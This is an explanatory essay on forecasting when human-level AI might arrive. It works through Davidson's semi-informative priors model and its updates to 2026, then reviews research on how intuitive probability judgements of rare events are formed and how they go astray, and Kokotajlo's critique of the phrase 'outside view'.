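Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a guide to the report by a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes the basic version as a series of yearly attempts, each with the same unknown chance of success. Suppose there is one virtual success and the first-trial probability is $1/N$. After $n$ failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is $1/(N+n)$. To find the chance that the next $m$ trials all fail, multiply their separate chances of failing. Nearly everything cancels:

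$$\frac{N+n-1}{N+n}\times\frac{N+n}{N+n+1}\times\dots\times\frac{N+n+m-2}{N+n+m-1}=\frac{N+n-1}{N+n+m-1}$$

The chance of at least one success is what remains:

$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

His central first-trial probability was 1/300. With 64 failures by the end of 2020 and 16 years left until the end of 2036, the formula gives 16/379, or about 4.2%. A first-trial probability of 1/2 ($N=2$) gives Laplace's 20%.

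The next table shows the chance of success over a 16-year period, first as it would have looked in 1956 and then after 64 failures.

| First-trial probability | From 1956 | After 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

On this model, the common argument that human-level AI must be far off because researchers have tried for decades and failed works only against someone who was very optimistic to begin with. The forecaster who gives 1.5% was already almost as pessimistic in 1956.

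The number of virtual successes matters less. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then 50 years of failure lower the yearly chance to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/150 with one and 1/105 with ten. Open Philanthropy's report rejects the drop to 1/600 as much too large and the drop to 1/105 as much too small, citing intuition in both cases. Its preferred range is 0.5 to 1 virtual successes. Using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the 4.2% to 3.6%.

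The start date can matter more. Moving it to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable, raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. Someone could also argue for starting in 5000 BC, because people have tried to automate their work since society began. That lowers the estimate to 0.22%, but only if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 trials instead of nearly 7,000, and the estimate for 2036 was about 3%.

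### The four reference classes

Since the first-trial probability matters most, Davidson tried to narrow it down with four reference classes.

| Reference class | Evidence | Suggested first-trial probability | How informative he judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past achievements, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; about 1/300 on a cautious reading and 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
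| Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | An assumed ten transformative projects, with fewer than 0.5 expected to succeed in ten years | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter version | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | An assumed two cases in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Records of how long they took to resolve | About 1/170 | Least informative |

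The 11 achievements in the first class are all successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often such fields fail. Taken at face value, their median of 75 years implies a first-trial probability of about 1/76 and a 10% chance by 2036. The cautious figure of 1/300, which gives a 25% chance of success within a century, allows for this selection bias and for the many separate abilities that human-level AI might need. The size of that allowance is a judgement, since there is no count of comparable fields that failed.

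The second class contains no outcomes. It tests whether the method would predict too many revolutions if applied to every ambitious project at once. The check is sensible, but the "fewer than 0.5" is itself a forecast. Davidson thought the class highly relevant in principle but put very little stock in the precise numbers.

The third class puts a number on a common objection, that if human-level AI would transform society, it should be at least as rare as other developments that have done so. To get a yearly chance from two cases, he assumed that the chance rises and falls with the pace of technological progress. He also conceded that few past developments, and possibly none, had an impact comparable to that of human-level AI.

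The last class comes closest to an ordinary base rate. AI Impacts had recorded how long notable conjectures stayed open, without selecting them for difficulty, and found that an open conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in the next year. This class had the best data, but he thought it was the least similar to building human-level AI. He describes all four arguments as fairly weak.

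He chose these classes because they gave him usable constraints, and he did not claim they were the most relevant. Reviewers suggested others, including hard business problems, ancient ambitions such as immortality, and the time between a technology's conception and its arrival, as with computers (Babbage to Turing) and flight (the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers). The choice matters a lot, because a median of about 100 years would imply a probability of 8.9% by 2036, while a median of about 2,000 years would imply 0.8%.

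Davidson combined the four results without a formula, settling on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He said that if he had to pick a number, it would be about 1/300, perhaps higher. He thought a reasonable person could differ from his estimates by a factor of three or more in either direction. Changing 1/300 by a factor of three moves the answer for 2036 from 4.2% to as low as 1.6% or as high as 8.9%.

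### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit for research, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Open Philanthropy's report therefore adds a second version, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. If the field grows by a steady percentage, each year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

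Davidson took 4.3% a year, the long-run growth rate of research effort in the United States, as the normal pace. For AI he used 11%, based on the growth in published papers. At that rate, a year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. This raises the number of past failures in the formula from 64 to about 159 and the number of trials to come from 16 to about 40, so the estimate for human-level AI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to about 8%.

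Both growth rates are debatable. The growth rates for AI in his sources ranged from 3% to 21%, and he called any choice of a normal growth rate somewhat arbitrary. Doubling the normal rate to 8.6% lowers his estimate to 5.1%.

In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing anyone has used to develop an AI system. To compare computing with research, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, while total research effort roughly doubled. A factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings, so he treated one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings of computing. This gave a 7% chance of human-level AI by 2036 if the largest training run that year cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

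He also tried some guesses based on biology. One gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by the time a system had used as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years, which he put at $10^{24}$ operations. Another used the computation performed by all nervous systems over evolutionary history, about $10^{41}$ operations. He didn't literally believe any of these hypotheses and admitted that they departed somewhat from the spirit of the exercise. Averaging the methods gave 15%.

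### From three versions to one number

The final estimate mixes the three versions and a fourth possibility, that human-level AI can't be built at all. Davidson gave each an initial weight, then reduced the weight of any version under which the failure to build human-level AI by 2020 was surprising. Suppose a forecaster gives two versions equal weight, and the chance of success by 2020 was 80% under the first and 1% under the second. The failure was about five times as likely under the second (99% against 20%), so the weight on the first falls from 50% to 17%.

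| Input | Low | Central | High | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 | Judgement guided by the reference classes |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Mostly intuition |
| Start date | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% later | 20% on 1956, 80% later | The field's founding, or the arrival of brain-scale computing |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% | Intuition |
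| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% | Intuition |
| Weight on computing | 0% | 30% | 40% | Intuition |
| Weight on "impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% | Intuition |
| Yearly growth in research | 7% | 11% | 16% | Mainly publication data |
| Largest training run in 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion | A colleague's tentative forecasts |
| **Chance by the end of 2036** | **1.3%** | **7.5%** | **18%** | |

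He says outright that he chose the four rows of weights by intuition. The weights matter a good deal, since the central estimates for the three versions are 4%, 8% and 15%. A reader who trusts only the calendar-year version gets about half his headline figure, and one who trusts only the computing version gets nearly double the headline figure.

He also sometimes used his intuition about what final probability would be reasonable to limit the inputs, adjusting each until they fitted together. This is a respectable way to reason, and he rejected Laplace's rule in much the same way, because its answer for 1966 was absurd. But it means that someone who already feels that human-level AI by 2036 is unlikely can't treat the 8% as independent support for that feeling.

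### The same formula in 2026

The calendar-year formula is quick to update. For a 2036 deadline, failures and remaining years always add up to 80, so the denominator stays at 379 and each year without success lowers the estimate by 1/379, or about a quarter of a percentage point. At the start of 2026, with 69 failures and 11 years left, the estimate was 2.9%. If nobody has built human-level AI by the end of 2026, there will be 70 failures and 10 years left, and the estimate will be 2.6%.

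The probability has fallen since 2020 almost entirely because less time is left before the deadline. The chance for any single year has barely changed, from 1/364 to 1/370. Any forecast with a fixed deadline falls this way unless new evidence raises the yearly chance. Here nothing can raise it, because the isolated forecaster learns only that human-level AI hasn't arrived. A year in which AI research stalls counts as one failure, the same as a year in which it comes very close to human level.

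Defining trials by increases in computing instead of by years doesn't solve this problem. Rapid growth in computing means more future trials, but each increase since 2020 also counts as a failed trial, no matter how much more capable the resulting system was.

When Davidson wrote, this missing evidence seemed to make human-level AI less likely, at least in the near future. He thought AI systems were too far from human level to reach it within a few years, citing running a company, writing a novel and conducting scientific research as tasks still well beyond them. Anyone who agreed could rule out success by 2025, which lowered his combined estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

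The evidence looks very different in late 2026. AI systems can draft a novel and carry out parts of a research project, though people still argue about the quality of the results. Spending has also grown faster than in his cautious scenario, in which the largest training run would cost $100 million in 2036. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that to train. Forecasters still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, but many of them put the chance of it arriving by 2036 far above 2.6%.

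None of this refutes the prior, which he offered as a starting point. The prior excludes everything known about AI's abilities and progress. By Bayes' rule, that evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 37 to raise the probability from 2.6% to 50%, or about 21 to raise it from 4.6%. Someone who quotes 2.6% as a current forecast has left that evidence out.

### Objections and replies

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum copy of Epoch AI's guide, accepted a series of trials as a reasonable simplification. But the commenter denied that a "first trial" was clearly defined and had a sensible probability, and called the result useless. It is hard to say what the first attempt at human-level AI was, or when it ended.

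Davidson's best reply is that the forecaster can drop the word "trial". His inputs give the probability that human-level AI will arrive within any given period. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success gives a 25% chance within a century and a 50% chance within 299 years. Those claims have a clear meaning even if nobody can identify a first trial. They also don't depend on the unit of time, because a forecaster who switches from years to months can choose a smaller first-trial probability that gives the same chance over the century. The critic can still ask why anyone should believe the 25%, and answering that means going back to the four reference classes.

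The model also assumes the same chance of success in every year, which is false, since nobody could have built human-level AI in 1957. He replies in part by starting the count later, and in part by dividing the goal into independent parts, all of which researchers must complete. Dividing the goal moves probability from the early years to later ones. If the chance of success within the first century stays at 25%, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100.

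This result depends on not knowing how many parts remain. If the forecaster knows that three independent parts are still unsolved after 64 years, and gives each the 20% chance from Laplace's rule, the chance of solving all three by 2036 is only 0.8%. A forecaster who looked at the state of AI research might therefore end up well above or well below the prior.

Another worry is that the same method would give too much probability to wild goals, such as turning lead into gold. Davidson answers that alchemy would get an earlier start date, a lower first-trial probability and a larger weight on being impossible. That seems right, but then the forecaster's opinion of the goal, which sets these inputs, mostly determines the estimate.

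Open Philanthropy published academic reviews of the report together with Davidson's replies. One reviewer thought the report was the most serious attempt at the question so far, but wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions. This reviewer doubted that the model could handle events that change the odds partway through, such as a government turning against AI research or one country attacking another to stop it from building human-level AI first. The reviewer also thought there were probably relevant factors that nobody had thought of. Davidson agreed about the missing factors and said readers should treat the results as one perspective.

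The same reviewer objected to merging the different versions into a single probability. A forecaster might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin known to be fair and to one of unknown bias, and the difference can't be seen from the number alone. The reviewer preferred to keep a weighted set of probabilities and choose the action that risks the least regret. In reply, Davidson worked through an example of how this could change a decision. Suppose that human-level AI is far off in four of five equally weighted forecasts and near in the fifth. Investing in safety research is worth 3 if it is near and 0 if it is far off, and not investing is worth 1 either way. Investing is worth 0.6 on average, so someone who maximises the average won't invest. But not investing can leave a person 2 worse off than the alternative, while investing can leave them only 1 worse off, so someone who wants to limit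 the worst regret will invest. Davidson had used a single number because it was the simplest place to start.

### Is it an outside view?

Davidson calls his approach an outside view and cites Kahneman. He concedes in a note that this slightly extends the term's usual meaning, but argues that the extension is justified because his considerations matter mainly for the comparisons they suggest with earlier technologies. Kokotajlo cites the report as a proper use of reference classes.

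The label fits because most of the report doesn't take into account what AI researchers have achieved or how. The versions based on computing are an exception, since they rely on the progress of image-recognition algorithms and on comparisons with the brain. Both involve claims about how human-level AI might come about.

The label fits the report's inputs less well. Seymour Fox could say that about 40% of curriculum teams had failed, and his estimate followed almost directly from that figure. In the report, only the mathematical conjectures provide a comparable statistic, and they had the least influence. The other classes consist of a list of successes, an expectation about the near future and two assumed cases. Intuition determined how much each version counted. The term in the report's title, "semi-informative prior", is more accurate. It describes a judgement narrowed by some weak comparisons.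 This is still better than a bare intuition because a critic can change any input and see how the answer changes.

The method has no track record. Davidson suggested, as future research, collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, applying his method to them and checking whether the forecasts were well calibrated.

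## Priors that come from intuition

Davidson used intuition to choose some of the inputs to a formula. Many forecasters turn a feeling directly into a probability, without a formula. They usually reason that the event would be rare and surprising, so it is improbable. Whether that follows depends on what they mean by "surprising".

### Three meanings of "surprising"

In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power by splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". In December 1942, a team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor. In 1933, the statement "atomic power would be surprising" could have meant any of three things.

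They could have meant that such successes were rare. Suppose they had counted 200 proposed sources of power and found that four had worked. That would be a base rate of 2%, and anyone who doubted it could check the count or object to the choice of reference class.

They could have meant that atomic power was unlikely on their model of how atoms behave, which was Rutherford's reason. Physicists split atoms by firing particles at them, and nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. The physicist Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's speech and soon thought of something the model left out, a chain reaction in which the particles released by one atom split others. A probability based on a model is only as reliable as the model, but critics can at least check the model for omissions.

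Or they could have meant that a city running on a lump of metal sounded bizarre, which reflects what they were used to. That supports a low probability only if things that sound bizarre to them seldom turn out to be true, and that claim needs its own evidence.

A base rate comes from counting past cases, and people may not notice when they are relying on something else. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a student called Julie who could read fluently at the age of four. When asked to guess her final grade average at university, most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as her early reading. Early reading and university grades are only weakly related, so the guess should be much closer to the average student's grade. People have judged how impressive her reading was instead of answering the harder question of what her grades will be.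 Similarly, someone who wonders how likely a strange event is may judge only how strange it is, and sincerely believe that they have estimated a probability.

### Improbable sequences and detailed scenarios

Suppose you flip a fair coin 20 times and write down the result. The chance of getting exactly that sequence was

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or about one in a million. Every other sequence had the same chance, and one of them had to occur. A less detailed description of the same flips can be far more probable. "Exactly ten heads" covers 184,756 of the possible sequences, so its chance is about 18%.

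Forecasts depend on the description in the same way. A scenario that names the year, the company and the software fault that lead to a disaster is very improbable however dangerous the technology is, and so is an equally detailed scenario in which everything goes well. A critic can rightly call the first scenario too specific to be likely, but most people want to know the combined probability of all the scenarios that end in disaster.

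Twenty heads in a row is as probable as any other exact sequence of fair coin tosses, but it is reasonable to find it more suspicious because a rival hypothesis makes it much more probable. Suppose one coin in 10,000 is two-headed. Such a coin always produces twenty heads, while a fair one does so about once in a million attempts. Seeing twenty heads therefore raises the odds that the coin is two-headed from 1:9,999 to about 105:1. A mixed sequence would have ruled out the two-headed coin.

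Ordinary evidence can also overcome a very low prior. Any particular sequence of twenty coin flips has a prior of about one in a million. If a friend who reads out such sequences correctly 99% of the time reads you a mix of heads and tails, you should be about 99% sure that it is right, because a random mistake would have been very unlikely to produce that particular sequence. This reasoning works less well for a report of twenty heads, or of a miracle, because people who are joking or lying are more likely to choose something remarkable.

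### When intuition deserves trust

Klein had spent much of his career studying experts with impressive intuitions, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had mostly studied errors. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert but mostly agreed. Both accept the economist Herbert Simon's account, in which intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". The expert notices a cue that brings back something stored in memory, and that memory supplies the answer.

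Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. A few of these signs were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

On this account, skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that indicate what will happen, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The first four rows of the table draw on Kahneman and Klein's examples, and the last applies the same conditions to an unprecedented event.

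| Judgement | Is the environment regular? | Is the feedback quick and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse judges whether a newborn has an infection | Yes, even if the signs are hard to name | Yes, from blood tests |
| A poker player judges a bet | Yes, though luck decides many hands | Yes, after each hand |
| A trader judges whether a share is too cheap | Hardly, because the price already reflects public information | Quick, but mostly luck |
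| An expert forecasts politics decades ahead | Hardly | Late, sparse and ambiguous |
| Anyone judges the chance of a first nuclear exchange | Probably not very | None on the exchange itself until it happens |

An unprecedented event can still belong to a regular environment, as a very large asteroid impact does. But astronomers learned those regularities by measurement, and nobody has had the practice needed to develop an intuition for them. When an event depends on politics or invention, the environment may be too irregular for anyone to learn. Kahneman and Klein consider what would have happened if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody can say how.

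The lack of feedback is a problem even in a regular environment. Someone who predicted every January that there would be no nuclear exchange that year would have been right every time since 1949. Their success, like the 77-year record, hardly helps to distinguish one small yearly chance from another, but it may make them more confident.

Confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to its accuracy. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt that he knew each candidate.

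Experts may also carry confidence over from a related task they are skilled at. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some tasks in a profession but not others, and they think this is normal for professionals. A financial analyst, for example, may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but bad at judging whether its shares are underpriced. An AI researcher may have a well-trained sense of whether an experiment is going wrong, because the results arrive within days, but no practice at judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe in thirty years.

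An intuition that fails both conditions might still be correct, but nobody, including the person who has it, has a reason to trust the number.

### How intuitive probabilities change with the question

Intuition is unreliable about how often rare events happen, even when good counts exist. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked students and members of the League of Women Voters to estimate how many people died each year from each of 41 causes. People thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. Lichtenstein and colleagues traced such errors to how often people heard about a cause and how easily they could remember or imagine it. Warnings about these influences didn't help people correct for them. Nobody can remember an event that has never happened, so a judgement of its probability may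 depend heavily on how easy it is to imagine.

The way someone divides up the possibilities also affects their estimates. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, such as a flat battery or a faulty fuel system, with a last category for "all other problems", and asked how many failures out of 100 belonged in each category. People who saw the full diagram put about 8 in the last category. Others saw a version without the starting system, the ignition system or vandalism. Based on the first group's answers, they should have put about 47 failures in the last category, but they put only 14 there. Experienced mechanics made a smaller version of the same mistake, raising the last category about half as much as they should have. Splitting one category into two also made people give it more weight in total.

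In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible explanations for why people neglect the last category. People may find it hard to think of the missing causes, be unsure which causes belong where, or trust that whoever drew the diagram included the important ones. Trusting the diagram is reasonable if its author knew what to include, but nobody can know what a list of possible catastrophes should include.

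In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found a more general pattern, in which the probabilities people give to the parts of an event add up to more than the probability they give to the whole. They asked Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave a probability of 58% on average, while the answers of students who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicides and the rest separately. The true figures were about 92% and 8%, so judging the causes separately brought the estimate for natural causes closer to the truth but moved the estimate for unnatural causes further from it.

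Tversky and Koehler explain this by supposing that people judge how much support each description has and compare the two sides:

$$P(A \text{ rather than } B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}, \qquad s(A) \leq s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

Here $s$ is the support for a description, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are separate parts that together make up $A$. The inequality means a list of the parts can seem better supported than a single name for the whole. Suppose "disaster" has a support of 1 and "no disaster" has 19, so the probability of disaster is 5%. If someone lists four kinds of disaster and each has a support of 0.5, the total support for disaster becomes 2 and the probability rises to 9.5%. If they instead list ways to avoid disaster and this doubles the support for "no disaster", the probability falls to 2.6%, and doing both brings it back to 5%.

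A forecaster who writes only disaster scenarios, as Carpenter and colleagues propose, should therefore expect the estimate to rise partly because the list is longer. But writing none leaves the unprecedented event in the "all other problems" category, whose probability people underestimate. Listing scenarios with and without a disaster seems fairer, although the two effects may not cancel out.

Splitting a single route into steps that must all happen can push the estimate down instead. A cautious person who never gives any step more than 90% will estimate at most 35% for a ten-step route, even if every step is nearly certain.

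### Described risks and experienced ones

People also treat a rare outcome differently depending on how they learn about it. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students six choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and pressed them as often as they liked to see sample results before choosing one.

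Students who read a description of the gambles gave rare outcomes too much weight, while those who learned by sampling gave them too little. When the choice was between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, 36% of those who read the description took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled. When it was between a 25% chance of winning 3 and a 2.5% chance of winning 32, 64% of those who read the description chose the less likely prize, compared with 12% of those who sampled.

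This is partly because the second group saw so few results. They typically tried each button about seven times, and an outcome with a 10% chance doesn't appear in seven tries about 48% of the time. The experiment measured choices, so it shows how much rare outcomes influenced people, not what probabilities they would have stated.

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) describes much the same contrast in forecasting. People mostly treat very small probabilities as zero, but overweight them when asked to think about them. Nobody has seen an unprecedented event happen, so people can easily ignore it in daily life until a survey question describes it to them. The same person may therefore dismiss an event when making plans but give it a probability of several per cent on a questionnaire.

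### Odds or percentages

The largest effect of wording comes from a survey of the public that the institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risks, in which superforecasters and specialists made forecasts. The survey asked 912 college graduates for the chance of various disasters by 2100, and their median answers were 5% for human extinction and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The institute later asked the same group the question in a different form. People first saw about ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to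 1 in 30 million.

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Examples can influence an answer. Kahneman and Klein discuss experiments in which people say whether the average German car costs more or less than a given figure, then estimate the average. Kahneman and Klein would expect starting figures of $100,000 and $30,000 to produce estimates about $35,000 apart.

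Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes a further test in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the researchers removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest one that remained. Karger notes that these people may have been badly calibrated, or may just have wanted to say that the risk was very low, in which case the exact figure in an answer like "1 in 30 million" meant little.

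A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested a way to test whether people gave tiny answers because the examples they saw were rare events or because the examples were written as odds. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Another would see odds for more common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the first group still gave tiny answers, the rare examples would be responsible. If the second group did, the odds format would be responsible.

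The examples gave people a sense of scale, but that doesn't necessarily make the lower answers more accurate. In Karger's interview, an example did help with a risk that has real statistics. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, first guessed that fewer than one American in a million dies from a bee or wasp sting. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. But she could reason that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and nobody has a similar way to compare lightning with extinction by AI. The lower answer also looks too low. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, puts the risk from asteroids and comets alone at about 1 in a million over a century, which is 15 times the public's median for extinction from every cause by 2100.

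The ratio of the two risks hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. Medians can hide large changes in individual answers, but people seem to have had a steadier idea of how the risks compared than of how large they were. Buehler's thesis students were likewise better at predicting the order than the dates.

Karger also recalls a podcast on which Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and answered about 15%. In conversation, 15% can mean "probably not", but it is a very high prior for extinction. A listener who puts her number into Bayes' rule may be treating it as more precise than she intended.

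### Are strange claims usually false?

Some people defend low intuitive priors because strange claims have a bad record. Kokotajlo calls this the anti-weirdness heuristic. Most claims about perpetual motion machines, miracle cures and the date of the end of the world have been false, and nobody has time to examine every new one. The heuristic also offers some protection against clever people, whose arguments for a bizarre conclusion may contain a mistake that the listener can't find. The bizarreness of the conclusion is a fair reason to suspect one.

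This is a sensible defence, but it supports a smaller adjustment than people often make. Suppose 60% of false claims in some field sound strange and 20% of true ones do. Strangeness then has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and lowers a prior of 10% to about 3.6%. Lowering it to one in a million would require a ratio of about 1/111,000. At most one true claim in 111,000 could then sound strange, even if every false claim did. Too many true claims have sounded strange for that to be plausible. Educated people once doubted that stones fell from the sky, that continents moved and that the platypus was a real animal.

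Nobody seems to have measured the real ratio. A researcher would need a collection of old claims, each rated for how strange it sounded before anyone knew whether it was true. Modern readers can't easily supply those ratings, because ideas like air travel no longer seem strange to them. The collection would also need to include the true claims that people found unremarkable and the false ones that everyone has forgotten. Hanson's proposed count of "unprecedented" predictions would be a start.

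The ratio probably also depends on who is making the claim. Nearly all strange claims in anonymous leaflets are false, but a larger share should be true among strange claims that have survived years of specialists trying to refute them. Leaflets are therefore a poor reference class for claims of the second kind.

An event can also come to sound less strange without becoming more probable, because people get used to ideas they hear repeatedly. In other cases the strangeness fades because the world has changed. The claim that a computer would soon hold a conversation on any subject sounded outlandish to most people in 2010 and ordinary in 2025. A forecaster who has already set a low prior because an event lacks precedents shouldn't lower it again because the event sounds strange, if the lack of precedents is the only reason it does.

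Kahneman and Klein count the ability to notice that a case is abnormal as a genuine skill. A good doctor who senses that a patient's symptoms don't fit any familiar illness starts searching deliberately for the right diagnosis. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who finds an event strange has reason to put less trust in their intuitive estimate, because their experience may not apply.

### Hidden knowledge and unavoidable judgement

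Another defence of intuition is that it may summarise a great deal of knowledge. Someone who has read about technology and politics for thirty years may sense that a forecast is wrong without being able to list the cases behind the feeling, just as the neonatal nurses were right without being able to list their cues.

The nurses' intuition passed checks that a forecaster's would need to pass too. Blood tests confirmed their judgements, researchers identified the cues, and nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then went into a training programme. A forecaster could try to work out which features of an event make it seem unlikely and test whether those features predicted failure in other cases, or could show a good record on related questions. The superforecasters have such a record only on short-range questions.

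*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* compared experts and laypeople. It found that people who knew more about a subject were less affected by categories missing from a fault tree, but still didn't fully allow for them.

Defenders of intuition can also point out that every other method needs judgement somewhere, including for Freitas-Groff's weights, Carlsmith's six steps and most of Davidson's inputs. But how a forecaster uses judgement matters. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and there was no clear difference in 65.

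Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency. In one study, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Lewis Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each test score, then used those weights to judge new patients. These formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. A formula gives the same answer whenever the scores are the same, whereas a person may reach different conclusions about the same case on different days.

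These results don't transfer directly to unprecedented events, because a statistical formula needs a body of similar cases. Showing that a bare intuition is as good as a structured estimate would require comparing the two on questions that had little precedent and whose answers later became known. Until someone does that, a forecaster can check whether an intuition is stable by answering the same question a month later, in odds as well as percentages, and with the possibilities divided differently. An estimate that moves from 2% to 1 in 30 million is no use as a prior, though a stable estimate could still be wrong. When Karger spoke to 80,000 Hours, his institute had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters.

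## How the words "prior" and "outside view" hide where a number comes from

When someone says "on priors, about 2%" or "that's unlikely on the outside view", the listener has to guess whether the estimate came from a count, a formula or a hunch. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *Taboo "Outside View"* is mostly about this problem, and in it he wanted people to stop using the phrase "outside view" altogether. Two years earlier, he had summarised the research on forecasting tournaments and concluded that people should use the outside view far more.

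### One name for eight methods

As far as Kokotajlo could tell, "outside view" originally meant only forecasting from a reference class. He cites the definition in Kahneman and Lovallo's 1993 paper and thinks Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* uses the phrase the same way.

He then lists the things people had come to call the outside view, based on his "fuzzy memory" of hundreds of conversations with dozens of people. The table covers seven of his eight items.

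| Method | What someone might say | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting from a reference class | "40% of teams like ours never finished" | A count of similar cases |
| Extending a trend | "It has grown 3% a year for decades, so it will again" | Past values, and an assumption that the trend continues |
| Averaging several methods | "That model is convincing, but I'll give it half the weight" | The methods, plus a judgement about the weights |
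| Correcting for bias | "People I know are too excited about this, so I'll move my date back" | A judgement about the size of the bias |
| Deferring to many people | "Most of the experts in the survey disagree" | Whatever methods those people used |
| The anti-weirdness heuristic | "It sounds like science fiction" | A sense of strangeness |
| Priors | "This sort of thing hardly ever happens" | Sometimes a reference class, sometimes raw intuition |

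The eighth item is researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive. It also appears on his second list of things people call the inside view, along with detailed causal models, specialist knowledge and trust in a few particular people. Cotra's model looks like an inside view compared with a simple extrapolation of economic growth, but like an outside view compared with taking the word of one AI company's chief executive.

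Kokotajlo expects someone to object that the first list does have a common thread. Intuition is often unconscious pattern-matching, so perhaps an intuitive prior is a reference class forecast that the forecaster can't spell out. He grants the connection but says he could shuffle the items on both lists and come up with several distinctions at least as principled. The two kinds of forecast also differ in practice, because a forecaster who counted cases can show them to a critic, who may find that half of them don't belong, whereas a critic can't examine cases that the forecaster can't name.

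### Borrowed standing

His simplest complaint is that he can't tell from the phrase what the speaker did. When he asked people why something seemed unlikely "on the outside view", some had a reference class and data, as Davidson did, and others just thought the idea sounded weird.

Kokotajlo also thinks the phrase "outside view" encouraged a bad method, in which people make an outside-view estimate, add an inside-view estimate only if they feel like experts, and average the two with weights chosen by intuition. Tetlock's advice, as Kokotajlo summarises it, is to break the question into parts, look for base rates for the parts, adjust cautiously, try again from other angles and combine the results. This advice doesn't reserve the inside view for experts, who often did badly in Tetlock's research when they relied on it.

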